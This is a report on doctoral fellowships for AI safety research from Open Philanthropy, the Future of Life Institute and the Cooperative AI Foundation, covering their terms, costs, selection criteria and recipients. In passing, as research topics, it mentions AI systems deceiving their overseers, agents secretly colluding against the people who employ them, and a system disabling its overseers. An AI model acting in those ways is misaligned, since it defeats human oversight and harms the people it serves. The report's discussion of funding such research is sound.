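# Doctoral fellowships for AI safety research and the careers of their recipients

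## The fellowships: who pays, what they offer and how many they fund

A doctoral fellowship is an award to a named PhD student that pays a stipend, and often tuition, independently of the supervisor's grants. Since 2018, three philanthropic programmes have made such awards to students who work on AI safety or might later do so. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, announced a class of its Open Phil AI Fellowship each year from 2018 to 2022. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has given the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety since 2022. The Cooperative AI Foundation, an English charity, named its first PhD fellows in January 2025. The funders' lists include 86 awards to 81 people, five of whom held two awards at once.

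AI safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people want, and to find out when they don't. Much of this work is recognisable computer science. One student tries to make an image classifier withstand inputs designed to fool it, and another tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Funders are interested because of what they expect from later, far more capable systems. Open Philanthropy said it funded its first class of fellows, in 2018, because progress in AI might change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did, most likely for the better, but with significant risks.

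Funders explain why they support this work in universities only in scattered remarks. Open Philanthropy wanted its fellows to form a community with like-minded students and professors. The Future of Life Institute says on its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page that it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". Such conflicts can arise because the companies that train the most capable models also employ many of the people who study those models' dangers. Another reason is that most research careers in machine learning begin with a PhD, and a student who spends five years on a subject tends to become a specialist in it.

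### Where the money for a PhD usually comes from

In the United States, PhD students in machine learning rarely pay their own tuition, and they receive a stipend to live on. The money usually comes from a research grant that the supervisor has won from a government agency or a company. The supervisor hires the student as a research assistant to do the work described in the grant. If there is no grant, the student can earn the stipend by teaching, which takes up much of the working week during term. Universities also offer their own fellowships, often for the first year, to attract the students they want.

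Doctoral funding differs by country. In Switzerland and Germany, doctoral students are often salaried university employees. British universities have a limited number of studentships, and applicants from abroad, who face higher fees, can win a place they cannot afford to take up. In its first call for applicants, the Cooperative AI Foundation assumed that a university or supervisor would normally cover tuition, and said its top-up awards would not replace that funding.

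Governments and companies also run outside fellowships. The commercial grants database Granted lists Meta's 2027 PhD fellowship as paying two years of tuition and $42,000 a year, which has to cover living costs and conference travel. Apple's fellowship is open only to students who are nominated by their university and have two or three years of their degree left, according to the Grainger College of Engineering's notice *Apple Scholars in AI/ML PhD Fellowship 2026*.

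An outside award frees a student from having to work on the subject of a supervisor's grant. A student paid from a grant on medical imaging, for example, has to work on medical imaging, even if they would rather study something else. The award can also change who supervises the student, since a professor with no spare grant money (perhaps a new one, or one whose subject no agency supports) can take on a student whose stipend is already paid. Where admission and funding are separate decisions, the award can determine which university the student attends, or whether they do a PhD at all.

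A student with a fellowship still has to be admitted and find a professor willing to supervise. The lab's computers and co-authors also influence the student's choice of topic, whoever pays the stipend. If the student already had full funding, the award may mostly save the department money, which it can then spend on another student. The three funders set different terms for applicants who already had funding.

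### The Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 to 2022

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and most of the money for them has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Both organisations published a notice for each class of fellows, and the figures in the two notices do not always match.

The terms hardly changed while the programme ran. For the round that closed in October 2019, Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* entry lists a stipend of $40,000 a year, $10,000 a year for research costs, and tuition and fees, all until the end of the fifth year of the PhD. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) lists the same sums a year later and adds that full-time students in any country could apply, whatever their topic within AI. Because support ended with the fifth year, the awards varied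 considerably in length. An incoming student could expect five years of support, while someone who won the award towards the end of the second year had about three to come.

The last call for applications loosened this rule a little. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a post to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, Bergal (2021) offered up to five years of support, with possible renewal after that. Adam Gleave, who won a fellowship in that round, was already in his fifth year at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy announced his award, and he would have received very little under the older rule. Bergal also said explicitly that students who already had funding could apply if the mission and community appealed to them. So Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for students who would have done a PhD anyway, perhaps to give them freedom to choose their topics and contact with other fellows.

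In each announcement from 2018 to 2021, Open Philanthropy said it planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to get to know one another and meet other researchers with the same interests. In the 2022 announcement, it still hoped for a community with a culture of trust and debate but left out the sentence about gatherings.

Open Philanthropy published a rough total for each class and warned that future tuition and exchange rates could change it. The totals add up to $8.71 million for 41 fellows, or about $212,000 each. Five years of stipend and research money would come to $250,000 before tuition, so the average fellow must have received well under five years of full support from Open Philanthropy. The average ranged from about $291,000 per fellow in the 2019 class to about $167,000 in the 2022 class. Some of this variation will be due to the length of the awards and some to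 tuition, which differs greatly between an American private university and a Swiss public one.

Sources disagree about the size of the class of 2021. Open Philanthropy's page gives a total of four fellows and about $1.0 million, but includes names and biographies for five people. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* notice for the same class lists five fellows and $1.3 million. The $300,000 difference is roughly the cost of funding one fellow. A fifth fellow may have joined after Open Philanthropy wrote its paragraph, or one may have dropped out and somebody corrected the count and the sum but left the biography in place. Both explanations fit the figures equally well, and neither organisation's page resolves the discrepancy. This report uses a count of five because five people are named.

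The figures for the class of 2018 also differ. Open Philanthropy lists $1,245,000 and Good Ventures lists $1,135,000, both for seven fellows. The funder had said it might revise its estimates, so probably only one of the websites was updated. Using the Good Ventures figures for both mismatched classes raises the total for all five classes from $8.71 million to $8.9 million. The difference matters little, but it means the programme's cost can't be stated reliably to the nearest hundred thousand dollars.

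### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, since 2022

The Future of Life Institute opened its programme, named after Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, in autumn 2021. Its first round closed on 29 October, the same day as Open Philanthropy's last round. The institute's partner is the Beneficial AI Foundation. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, the money came from a $665.8 million donation by Buterin, but the same entry misnames the partner, so the figure needs a better source.

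The stated terms of the Future of Life Institute's fellowship closely resemble those of Open Philanthropy's. The institute's fellows get tuition and fees for five years of the PhD, with an extension possible, and $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. The stipend is $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and depends on local conditions elsewhere. The institute invites fellows to online and in-person events and asks them to accept a condition about later jobs at AI companies. The other two programmes' published terms include no comparable condition.

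Open Philanthropy accepted students from any area of AI, while the institute wants people who plan to work on AI existential safety, its term for research that analyses the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI or could greatly reduce it. Students already in a PhD are eligible if they "would not otherwise have funding" for such research. This condition comes close to testing whether the award makes a difference, and Open Philanthropy had nothing like it. It is unclear how strictly the institute applies it. An applicant can have a stipend and still have no money for this subject, and only the student and the supervisor know how much freedom the existing grant allows.

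The institute also spends money earlier than the other funders do, by refunding shortlisted applicants the fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes. These fees are small compared with five years of tuition, but the refunds reach people before they have chosen a university, when an outside award can make the most difference.

In its first year the programme overlapped heavily with Open Philanthropy's. The institute lists eight fellows for 2022, and five of them (Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin) also belonged to the 2022 Open Phil class. Open Philanthropy marked the five with an asterisk and said that the two funders split their funding equally. It called them "Postdoctoral" fellows, apparently by a slip, since its own biographies describe all five as current or incoming PhD students and the institute lists them under its PhD programme. (The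 institute has a separate postdoctoral fellowship, which may be where the word came from.)

If the $1.84 million that Open Philanthropy stated for 2022 is its own share alone, it paid in full for six fellows and half for five, the equivalent of eight and a half full fellowships. That is about $216,000 per full fellowship, much closer to earlier years than the $167,000 that comes from dividing by eleven. The overlap also means that a second, separate funder chose more than half of the institute's first class. Since Open Philanthropy had chosen those five, it seems likely that it would have paid their whole cost if the Buterin fellowship had never existed, but neither funder has confirmed this.

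Later classes were small, with three fellows in 2023 and two each in 2024 and 2025. The institute accepted applications for another round until 21 November 2025, but its list has no PhD fellows for 2026.

### The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, since 2025

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people with different aims can work together, and of what goes wrong when many systems interact. A typical worry is that two AI agents might secretly collude against the people who employ them. The foundation started a PhD programme in this field with a call for applications that closed on 14 October 2024.

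The foundation accepts applications from any region and any department of an accredited university. Applicants can apply before or after a PhD programme has accepted them, and they need no nomination. They send a CV, a two-page research proposal and two reference letters. Staff screen the applications first, and outside researchers help with the full review if needed.

The Cooperative AI Foundation pays its fellows differently from the other two programmes. In its first call, it offered to top up each fellow's funding for living costs to $40,000 a year, so a student with a stipend of $25,000 would get $15,000. A student with $40,000 or more could still apply for the other benefits. The foundation argued that topping up spreads the benefit more fairly than giving everyone the same lump sum. Topping up also avoids merely replacing money the student already had, provided the university doesn't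 cut its own stipend in response. Some universities forbid students to combine partial awards, and the foundation promised to consider those cases individually.

In the first call, the foundation also promised to pay tuition where a student owed it, and to renew the fellowship each year of the PhD as long as the fellow kept working on cooperative AI. The questions and answers below the call give a limit of three years. They also give January 2026 as the date for results, although applicants in that round were to hear by the end of November 2024. Most likely somebody pasted answers from the second call into the first, and the original offer had no three-year limit, but a 2025 fellow would need to check the award letter to confirm this.

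The second call, which closed on 16 November 2025, was much less generous. The Cooperative AI Foundation now separated fellows from scholars. Every fellow would get research support, which included a yearly conference budget, a computing budget to fit the project, early access to new AI models where the foundation could arrange it, and travel to its events, some of them private. Only "a number of exceptional candidates" would also get the living scholarship, with the same ceiling of $40,000 and the same top-up rule. All support was limited to three years, and the foundation did not pay tuition. In February 2026, the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* added annual sums for wellbeing and productivity. It also described the scholars as the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three people out of 240 applications.

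As a result, nearly all the fellows of 2026 receive a budget and a network from the foundation but still depend on a supervisor, a teaching post or another award for their living costs. A doctoral fellowship usually means an award that pays a stipend, and by that definition most of them do not hold one from the foundation. The budget may well be useful, since computing time is expensive and students without a rich lab can be badly short of it. But it does not replace a stipend, so students paid from a grant on another subject remain tied to that grant.

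The third call is open and closes on 20 December 2026. The one-sentence summary at the top of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* lists what the ordinary award now consists of: budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, and access to a community of researchers. It does not mention the living scholarship, but a summary this short does not prove that the scholarship has ended.

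### Class sizes and acceptance rates

The table lists every class of the three programmes. Where a funder reported "more than" some number of applicants, the acceptance rate shown is slightly too high.

| Programme | Class | Fellows | Applicants | Share accepted | Funder's stated total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2018 | 7 | over 180 | 3.9% | $1,245,000 | Open Philanthropy |
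| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2019 | 8 | over 175 | 4.6% | $2,325,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2020 | 10 | over 380 | 2.6% | $2,300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2021 | 5 | 397 | 1.3% | $1,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | 2022 | 11 | not given | – | $1,840,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Buterin PhD Fellowship | 2022 | 8 | not given | – | not given | Future of Life Institute |
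| Buterin PhD Fellowship | 2023 | 3 | not given | – | not given | Future of Life Institute |
| Buterin PhD Fellowship | 2024 | 2 | not given | – | not given | Future of Life Institute |
| Buterin PhD Fellowship | 2025 | 2 | not given | – | not given | Future of Life Institute |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 2025 | 16 | 177 | 9.0% | not given | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 2026 | 14 | 240 | 5.8% | not given | Cooperative AI Foundation |

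Over its first four classes, Open Philanthropy took 30 people from more than 1,130 applications, fewer than one in 37. The Cooperative AI Foundation has also taken 30, from 417 applications, or about one in 14. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the two programmes. Open Philanthropy invited anyone interested in AI and willing to think about its long-term effects, and it offered a large sum with few conditions, which was bound to attract many applicants. The foundation asks for a research proposal on a fairly narrow subject, which keeps casual applicants away. The two programmes also received their applications at least three years apart.

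Class sizes did not track the number of applications. Applications to Open Philanthropy more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but the class grew by only two fellows. Applications rose slightly again for 2021, and the class halved. Open Philanthropy may have found fewer applicants it wanted that year, or more of those it accepted may have gone elsewhere, but the published numbers don't show which. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly received 35% more applications for 2026 but took two fewer fellows.

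The number of new fellows also fell sharply in 2023 and 2024. In 2022 the two programmes then running took on fourteen different people, the largest intake up to that point. Only five started in the next two years combined, all of them Buterin fellows, although public interest in AI and its risks rose steeply in that period, just after the release of ChatGPT. Numbers recovered in 2025, when the Cooperative AI Foundation took on its first class, of sixteen fellows. Most of the class of 2026 receive no stipend from the foundation.

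### What a student can still apply for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has a list of grants for its AI fellowship that ends with the class of 2022. The funder still supports individuals through its career development and transition funding, which it advertised in a December 2025 newsletter along with scholarships and other fellowships. It also closed a programme for people who wanted to work on technology policy in Washington, and on its *Technology Policy Fellowship* page it directed readers to the same funding.

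Open Philanthropy has also paid for degrees outside the fellowship. In 2018, the year of the first class of fellows, it recommended about $159,000 over two years to cover tuition, fees, living expenses and travel for two AI researchers while they studied. Good Ventures described the purpose as growing the field of technical AI safety, which was more direct than Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship that year.

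The Future of Life Institute has paused applications and will accept none in autumn 2026. It says it is using the pause to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, and it gives no date for reopening. The pause covers all its fellowships, according to its *Fellowships* page, including a smaller PhD programme on US-China AI governance that offers the same stipend, tuition and research money as the Buterin award. The institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* page lists three fellows for 2025 and two for 2026.

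Of the three main programmes, then, only the Cooperative AI Foundation's is open to new applicants in the autumn of 2026.

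## How each programme defined the research it would fund

The Cooperative AI Foundation required applicants for 2026 to have a research problem involving several agents, at least one of them an AI system. Open Philanthropy did not require any particular problem, while the Future of Life Institute wanted research connected to human extinction or a comparably bad outcome.

### Open Philanthropy's broad mandate

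Open Philanthropy said it had picked the class of 2018 because they were excellent students who knew the technical material, reasoned carefully, and wanted to put AI's large-scale consequences over the long run at the centre of their research. It repeated this list word for word for the class of 2020. These criteria describe the person and don't rule out any topic, and the 2020 notice in UCSB GradPost welcomed students from any area of AI. Open Philanthropy gave fellows what it called a broad mandate to work out which research would be most valuable, discuss it with one another, and act on their conclusions.

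The criteria later became stricter. According to *AI Fellowship*, the last version of the programme's web page, Open Philanthropy wanted students interested in research that makes advanced AI less likely to pose a global catastrophic risk, meaning an event bad enough to permanently worsen humanity's future or cause human extinction. It was willing to support topics it hadn't thought of, but it wanted a compelling case that the student's future research would reduce the risk.

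Applicants made that case in a two-page statement. A statement could succeed by proposing work on a topic that Open Philanthropy already considered directly valuable, or by showing careful reasoning about how the research related to catastrophic risk, even if the funder would not have picked the topic itself. Open Philanthropy explained that a student's motivations and reasoning can reveal more than their immediate plans. Two staff members, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, read the statements along with outside machine learning researchers. The staff described themselves as broadly comfortable with the field but not expert in any one discipline.

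The page also gave sample topics, most of them to do with AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are much more capable than the designers. Open Philanthropy sorted many of the topics into three groups:

- Reward learning is the attempt to have a system learn a complicated goal from people, through their behaviour or feedback, when nobody can write the goal down exactly.
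- Reliability covers systems that keep working on unfamiliar inputs, including inputs that an attacker has designed to cause errors.
- Interpretability means finding out how a trained model works internally.

The funder cautioned that not all work on these topics would help with alignment.

Fellows did not have to keep to the statement. They could change topics within AI, take their funding to another research group or university, or postpone it during an internship. Open Philanthropy also promised to do its best to keep supporting the work of fellows who wanted to leave academia and continue their research independently.

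The shift towards catastrophic risk was incomplete. Bergal's advertisement for the last round, in October 2021, still invited students who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI "a focus of their work", which is if anything looser than the wording of 2018. The advertisement made the programme's focus seem less strict than the instructions for the statement did.

### What Catherine Olsson said about the fellows

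Catherine Olsson, who worked on technical AI at Open Philanthropy and was one of two grant investigators for the class of 2020, wrote that its fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". She was commenting on a forum post that called for more scholarships for PhD students in AI safety. The post had listed the fellows among the early-career safety researchers whom funders already supported, and argued that a broader group of students would be worth funding too. Olsson referred readers to the programme's description and added that she was not setting out Open Philanthropy's whole case for the fellowship. The post's author replied that the justification for funding the fellows must then be quite different, and dropped them from the argument.

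If Olsson was right, Open Philanthropy was mainly supporting strong machine learning researchers who took the long-term effects of AI seriously, rather than funding safety research itself. It presumably hoped that some of them would later do useful work or influence their colleagues. Another participant in the discussion, an outsider, guessed that the funder might mostly be trying to use the fellowships to gain prestige for AI safety. That guess fits the criteria's emphasis on academic excellence.

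Open Philanthropy's other grants are also consistent with her description. It intended its two separate 2018 scholarships for "value-aligned" researchers, roughly those who shared its aims. It would have had less need for these scholarships if it had regarded the fellowship as its programme for committed safety researchers.

But Olsson gave no count, and the label is loose. One 2018 fellow wanted to make machine learning provably reliable in the presence of adversaries, which could count as safety research or as ordinary computer science. Olsson's comment also fits the early classes better than the last, because the 2022 fellows who also held a Buterin award had met the Future of Life Institute's much narrower definition.

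### The Future of Life Institute's definition

Research can qualify for funding from the Future of Life Institute by analysing how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, or by helping to prevent one through technical work. The institute defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for instance by causing human extinction.

To qualify as analysis, research has to examine the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which kinds of research could minimise the risk. A student might list technical problems and argue that solving them would make people safer. The institute would also accept an argument that an existing list is misguided. Its other example is to specify properties of AI systems that make a catastrophe much more or less likely, and to find ways of measuring them.

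Technical research qualifies if success could help reduce the existential risk from AI to extremely low levels. The institute gives these examples:

- interpretability and verification, to the extent that they help people judge whether a system could cause a catastrophe in situations unlike those it has met so far
- ways of giving AI systems objectives that don't reward dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving human overseers or amassing large amounts of resources
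- mathematical formalisms for analysing advanced AI, to the extent that they help predict or prevent catastrophes
- protection of advanced AI from cyberattacks
- solutions to the problems that analytical research has identified as important, or benchmarks that make it easier for others to work on them.

Because of the phrase "to the extent that", an applicant proposing a method for visualising the inside of a neural network would have to explain what someone could learn from the pictures about the model's future behaviour. The method would not qualify simply because it is interpretability research.

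Work to prevent lesser harms, such as collisions between autonomous vehicles or racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, does not automatically qualify for the fellowship. The institute calls this work valuable but out of scope. Work that makes AI systems more competent in general, such as improving generative models or building agents that can pursue goals with incomplete information about their surroundings, does not automatically qualify either. The institute does not say why it leaves out general competence, but it would be odd for a funder worried about highly capable AI to pay for more capability without a further reason.

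Either sort of work can still qualify if the student does it "as part of a coherent plan" for generalising and applying the results to minimise existential risk. Open Philanthropy was similarly willing to accept careful reasoning about an unlisted topic, but it treated that reasoning partly as evidence about the applicant, who could change topic the following year. Under the institute's rule, the plan makes the research eligible, so a talented student without one would not qualify even if the panel expected good ideas later.

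The institute's list of fellows now also includes three people for 2026, the last class before its pause.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's scoring

Like the institute, the Cooperative AI Foundation cares about the subject of the research, but it says more about how it ranks proposals. Its main criterion is the applicant's potential to do impactful, high-quality research in cooperative AI, whether technical or on governance. The foundation said that staff and outside experts selected the class of 2025 based on the potential impact of the proposal, academic excellence, and a dedicated interest in problems of cooperation among several agents. It used essentially the same considerations for 2026.

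For the first class, the Cooperative AI Foundation considered applicants' potential during and after the PhD, and counted their career aspirations as evidence. It dropped both points from the second call, which put more weight on the proposal and the applicant's existing skills. The foundation gave no reason, but it may have decided that applicants could too easily write down aspirations that were hard to check.

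Granted AI's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellows Program (2026 Cohort)*, a copy of the second call, includes the detailed requirements. A proposal had to concern cooperation or several agents, have results that could be relevant to the most advanced AI systems, including future ones, and aim to contribute in a major way to AI development that benefits society. Reviewers then considered four questions:

- How important would the results be for society if the research succeeded?
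- Is the research likely to succeed, and does this student have the ability to do it?
- How likely is it that very similar work would happen soon anyway?
- Could the research do harm, for example by helping others build more dangerous systems, and can the student reduce that risk?

The other two funders had no close equivalent to the question about similar work. The institute's condition that current students "would not otherwise have funding" concerns the student's finances, whereas the foundation asked whether similar research would be done anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* for ordinary grants adds that proposals with significant commercial potential are less likely to do well on this point. This probably applies to PhD students too, since the fellowship call said it used the same criteria as the foundation's regular grantmaking.

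A problem with several agents, as the foundation defines it, typically involves multiple AI agents, or multiple people and at least one AI agent. The foundation generally does not consider work on aligning one AI agent with one person, though that technically involves two agents. It also marks down work on the "fully cooperative setting", in which all the agents want the same thing, because it believes the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives. The foundation is interested in AI that serves cooperation, so work on helping people cooperate to build AI is not necessarily in scope.

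The foundation also wanted research with broad applications, and gave coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example that was narrower than it was looking for. It preferred tools for collective decision-making that could work for very large populations, or research on preventing the most severe conflicts involving AI systems. It also warned against research that depends heavily on features of today's systems that are likely to change, and against theory with assumptions so restrictive that the results have little bearing on real AI.

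### Four proposals under the three sets of criteria

To illustrate the differences, the table shows how four invented proposals would fare under each programme's published criteria. A real panel might reach different verdicts.

| Proposal | Open Phil AI Fellowship | Buterin PhD Fellowship | Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers that withstand distribution shift | Yes, a sample topic | Only with a plan that extends to existential risk | No |
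| Fairness in recidivism prediction | Possible, but harder under the last version of the criteria | Named as an exclusion, unless part of such a plan | No |
| Detecting deception in language models | Yes | Yes | Only with several agents |
| Reinforcement learning for teams of agents | Possible, depending on the student's reasoning | Only with a plan that extends to existential risk | Yes, but weaker if all the agents share one goal |

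Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A classifier trained to recognise pedestrians in daylight photographs, for example, may fail at night. Open Philanthropy listed robustness to distribution shift among its sample topics, and a 2020 fellow studied how models perform in unforeseen situations. Open Philanthropy was interested in the topic because a much more capable system could behave well in training and badly afterwards.

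The Future of Life Institute has the same concern, but a better pedestrian detector by itself mostly prevents road accidents, which the institute names as a lesser harm. The student would need to explain how the method could carry over from photographs to, for example, an advanced system that encounters a chance to disable its overseers. Some methods might carry over, but one that only works on images would be hard to justify. The proposal fails at the Cooperative AI Foundation because it involves only one AI system and no problem of cooperation.

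A student might study whether recidivism prediction software, which estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, makes more errors about one racial group than another, and how to correct this. The Future of Life Institute gives almost exactly this example of work outside its scope, so the applicant would need an unusually good plan. The student could, for example, use the software as a small test case for detecting when a model relies on information its designers told it to ignore, then extend the method to more capable systems, though the proposal would then have little to do with recidivism.

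Open Philanthropy could have funded the original version in 2020, when it accepted any topic within AI from excellent students with a serious interest in the long-term effects of AI. One of that year's fellows wanted machine learning to have equitable social effects. Under the last version of the criteria, the same applicant would have had to write a carefully reasoned statement of how fairness relates to catastrophic risk. That is possible, but many people who work on fairness have different concerns and might not want to. For the Cooperative AI Foundation, the subject is again the behaviour of a single system.

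A study of deception in language models might check whether a model's internal activity shows that it is stating something it represents as false. Open Philanthropy could easily have classed this as interpretability, and its further reading included a forum post on testing whether honesty generalises. The Future of Life Institute gives the deception of human overseers as an example of existentially risky behaviour, so the proposal would need little justification there.

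The Cooperative AI Foundation would probably reject a proposal to study how one model misleads one user, but a study of several models secretly coordinating to mislead the people supervising them would fit its programme well. The two projects could use nearly the same techniques to examine the models. One 2026 fellow plans to study the circuits inside models that make covert coordination possible.

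Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for doing well. It can also train several AI agents to act together, such as simulated warehouse robots that have to avoid one another. These robots usually share a reward, and the foundation said it was significantly less likely to score such work highly on impact, even though it involves multiple agents. This is a preference rather than a ban, and the first class included a fellow who studies how agents can learn cooperative skills from stored data. A proposal about negotiation between agents with different goals would still start with an advantage, while one that a robotics company would pay for might score lower because similar work would happen anyway.

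Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, research that improves teams of agents seems to count as increasing general competence. Open Philanthropy did support similar work when it gave a 2018 fellowship to a student who had built a poker-playing system that defeated top human players. It could fund the student without taking the view that poker research reduces risk, because it was judging the student.

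None of the four proposals would clearly satisfy all three funders as written. The study of deception would come closest if the student added a second model. That change is easy to make, which shows a weakness of written criteria. An applicant who knows what each panel is looking for can reframe a proposal without changing most of the research, while a less well-connected student with the same idea may not know how.

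### Funding able people or defined work

Open Philanthropy's approach made most sense when few people agreed on which problems mattered. Open Philanthropy said it aimed to let excellent researchers think this through for themselves. A PhD takes about five years, so a student who wrote a detailed plan in 2018 would have been finishing in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed what many machine learning researchers worked on, and holding the student to that plan would have been a waste. A broad call can also attract people who don't yet think of themselves as safety researchers, and some may become interested once they have time for the subject and colleagues to discuss it with.

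Applicants could easily profess an interest in the long-term effects of AI, especially when a stipend, research money and tuition depended on it. Even a student with a sincere interest could spend the whole PhD on something unrelated. Open Philanthropy had told fellows to follow their own judgement, so it could not then complain. This also made failure hard to define. If most fellows were not safety researchers, as Olsson said, a low number of safety papers would not by itself show that the programme had disappointed its funder.

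When a programme defines the research it will fund, specialists can judge whether a proposed experiment is feasible, and a year later the funder can compare the proposal with what the student has done. The definition also keeps a small foundation from spreading its money across the whole of AI, where companies and governments already spend far more than it can. The main drawback is rigidity. Renewal of a Cooperative AI fellowship depends on staying in the field, so a fellow who decides in the second year that aligning a single powerful system matters more than cooperation would lose the award by switching to that work, while an Open Phil fellow could have made the same change without asking.

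The case for a broad mandate was stronger in 2018 than it is now, because students today can choose among many more established problems in AI safety and a funder has less need to pay people to look for them. Open Philanthropy seems to have moved towards a narrower mandate, judging by the stricter wording of its last criteria. Any definition still depends on the funder's view of the subject, and a careful reader could disagree with several of the choices above. For example, the foundation's low opinion of fully cooperative settings rests on a belief about where the worst failures will occur, which nobody can yet check against experience with very advanced AI.

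### The supervisor's consent

The Future of Life Institute required PhD fellows to be admitted to a programme, to work on AI existential safety, and to have a supervisor who would confirm to the institute that they supported that work. Harvard FAS's funding notice, *Future of Life Institute*, describes a similar rule for the institute's postdoctoral fellowship, which requires a mentor to commit in writing. The obvious purpose is to ensure that supervisors support the research. A student whose professor dislikes the subject may get little advice and may be pressed to work on something else, even if the fellowship pays the stipend.

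Participants in an online discussion debated whether more people should do exploratory PhDs in AI safety, meaning PhDs that search for new approaches to the central problems of alignment rather than improve existing ones. One critic called the requirement reasonable, even necessary, but also a major problem, because professors have an incentive to promise support in order to get a funded student. The critic knew about a dozen professors on the institute's list of sympathetic academics at least slightly, and estimated that perhaps one and a half of them would really welcome such a student, though a newcomer could not tell which ones from the list.

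The institute also asked for a technical specification of the proposed research, which the critic thought unsuitable for ideas nobody has had yet. The annual progress report of about one page seemed fair to the critic, who nonetheless wanted the institute to be clearer about what it expected. The critic suggested that funders say outright that the purpose of the money was not success in journals, at conferences or in the eyes of professors, because no part of academia was set up to judge work on the core problems.

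Supporters of exploratory PhDs had a more favourable view of universities. They argued that a student with a hands-off supervisor gets three to five years, enough to try two or more risky ideas, and that funding secured in advance makes it harder for others to steer the work. They also said that supervisors benefit when their students do well. The critic was unconvinced, because a student who wanted to do something really new would have to ignore the opinions of the people around them.

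A participant who also made grants doubted that unconditional money would solve the problem, because one to three years of salary might achieve little for promising young researchers who lacked mentors, useful feedback, practical support or access to the most advanced models. Another participant, closer to the critic's position, asked why anyone who wanted to escape academic incentives should do a PhD. This participant thought a doctorate could help if it offered both deep expertise and real freedom, and that this combination was more likely in mathematics than in machine learning. The critic broadly agreed and also suggested philosophy and theoretical linguistics.

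The estimate of one and a half professors is weak evidence, because it was one person's guess about people they hardly knew, and the critic asked for better information. The point about incentives doesn't depend on the number, though, because supervisors can easily promise support and the institute would struggle to hold them to it. Dropping the requirement would not make more supervisors willing. It would let in students whose professors had openly refused to support their research, and who would therefore need a lot of luck.

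The other funders did not require a promise from the supervisor, but they still required a place at a university. Open Philanthropy required applicants to expect to be on a PhD programme, though it offered to try to support fellows who left academia, which gave unorthodox students another option. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks for two reference letters and confirmation of enrolment, and its warning about restrictive assumptions could count against very abstract theory. On paper, the Future of Life Institute is the most welcoming of the three to such theory, since it lists new formalisms and criticism of existing research agendas among the work it wants, but students still have to find a professor who wants that work too.

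## Who was chosen

Of the 83 people the three funders have chosen, 46 had a PhD place at Berkeley, Stanford or Oxford. Their subjects varied much more, at least in the early years. Open Philanthropy's first classes included a poker researcher and a student who wanted to make it cheaper to train models, while most of its last class worked on alignment or something close to it.

The main evidence about the fellows is the short biographies that the funders published. The Cooperative AI Foundation's are in the first person, so the fellows presumably wrote them. Fellows probably supplied the others too, since Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute published nearly identical texts about the students they shared. One of the few differences is that Erik Jenner wanted techniques that could scale to "arbitrarily powerful" systems in Open Philanthropy's version, but to "very powerful" ones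 on the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner* page. These biographies show what students wanted others to notice, which may not be what they spent most of their time on.

### The rosters

The total of 81 people given earlier used an earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's list, which had 15 PhD fellows. The current list has 17, with Joie Zhang and Lisa Thiergart added in a class of 2026. The institute also moved Yawen Duan from the class of 2023 at Cambridge to the class of 2026 at Oxford, which leaves two fellows for 2023. It does not explain the move, but Duan may have postponed the award, as Cassidy Laidlaw did after Open Philanthropy announced the class of 2022.

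Adding the 41 Open Phil fellows and 30 Cooperative AI fellows brings the total to 88 places. Five students held two awards at once, so the places went to 83 people.

Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, reported almost 100 applications to the first Buterin round, for eight PhD awards and one postdoctoral award. About one applicant in eleven succeeded, a much higher share than at Open Philanthropy. A panel of 25 outside academics chose the recipients.

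### Universities

The table shows where fellows were doing or about to start a PhD when the funder announced the award. The last column counts each person once. Zhijing Jin, who was at both the Max Planck Institute in Germany and ETH Zurich, appears under ETH.

| University | Open Phil | Buterin | Cooperative AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 12 | 6 | 6 | 22 |
| Stanford | 11 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
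| Oxford | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| MIT | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ETH Zurich | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Cambridge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| New York University | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Universities with one fellow | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| No PhD university given | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 41 | 17 | 30 | 83 |

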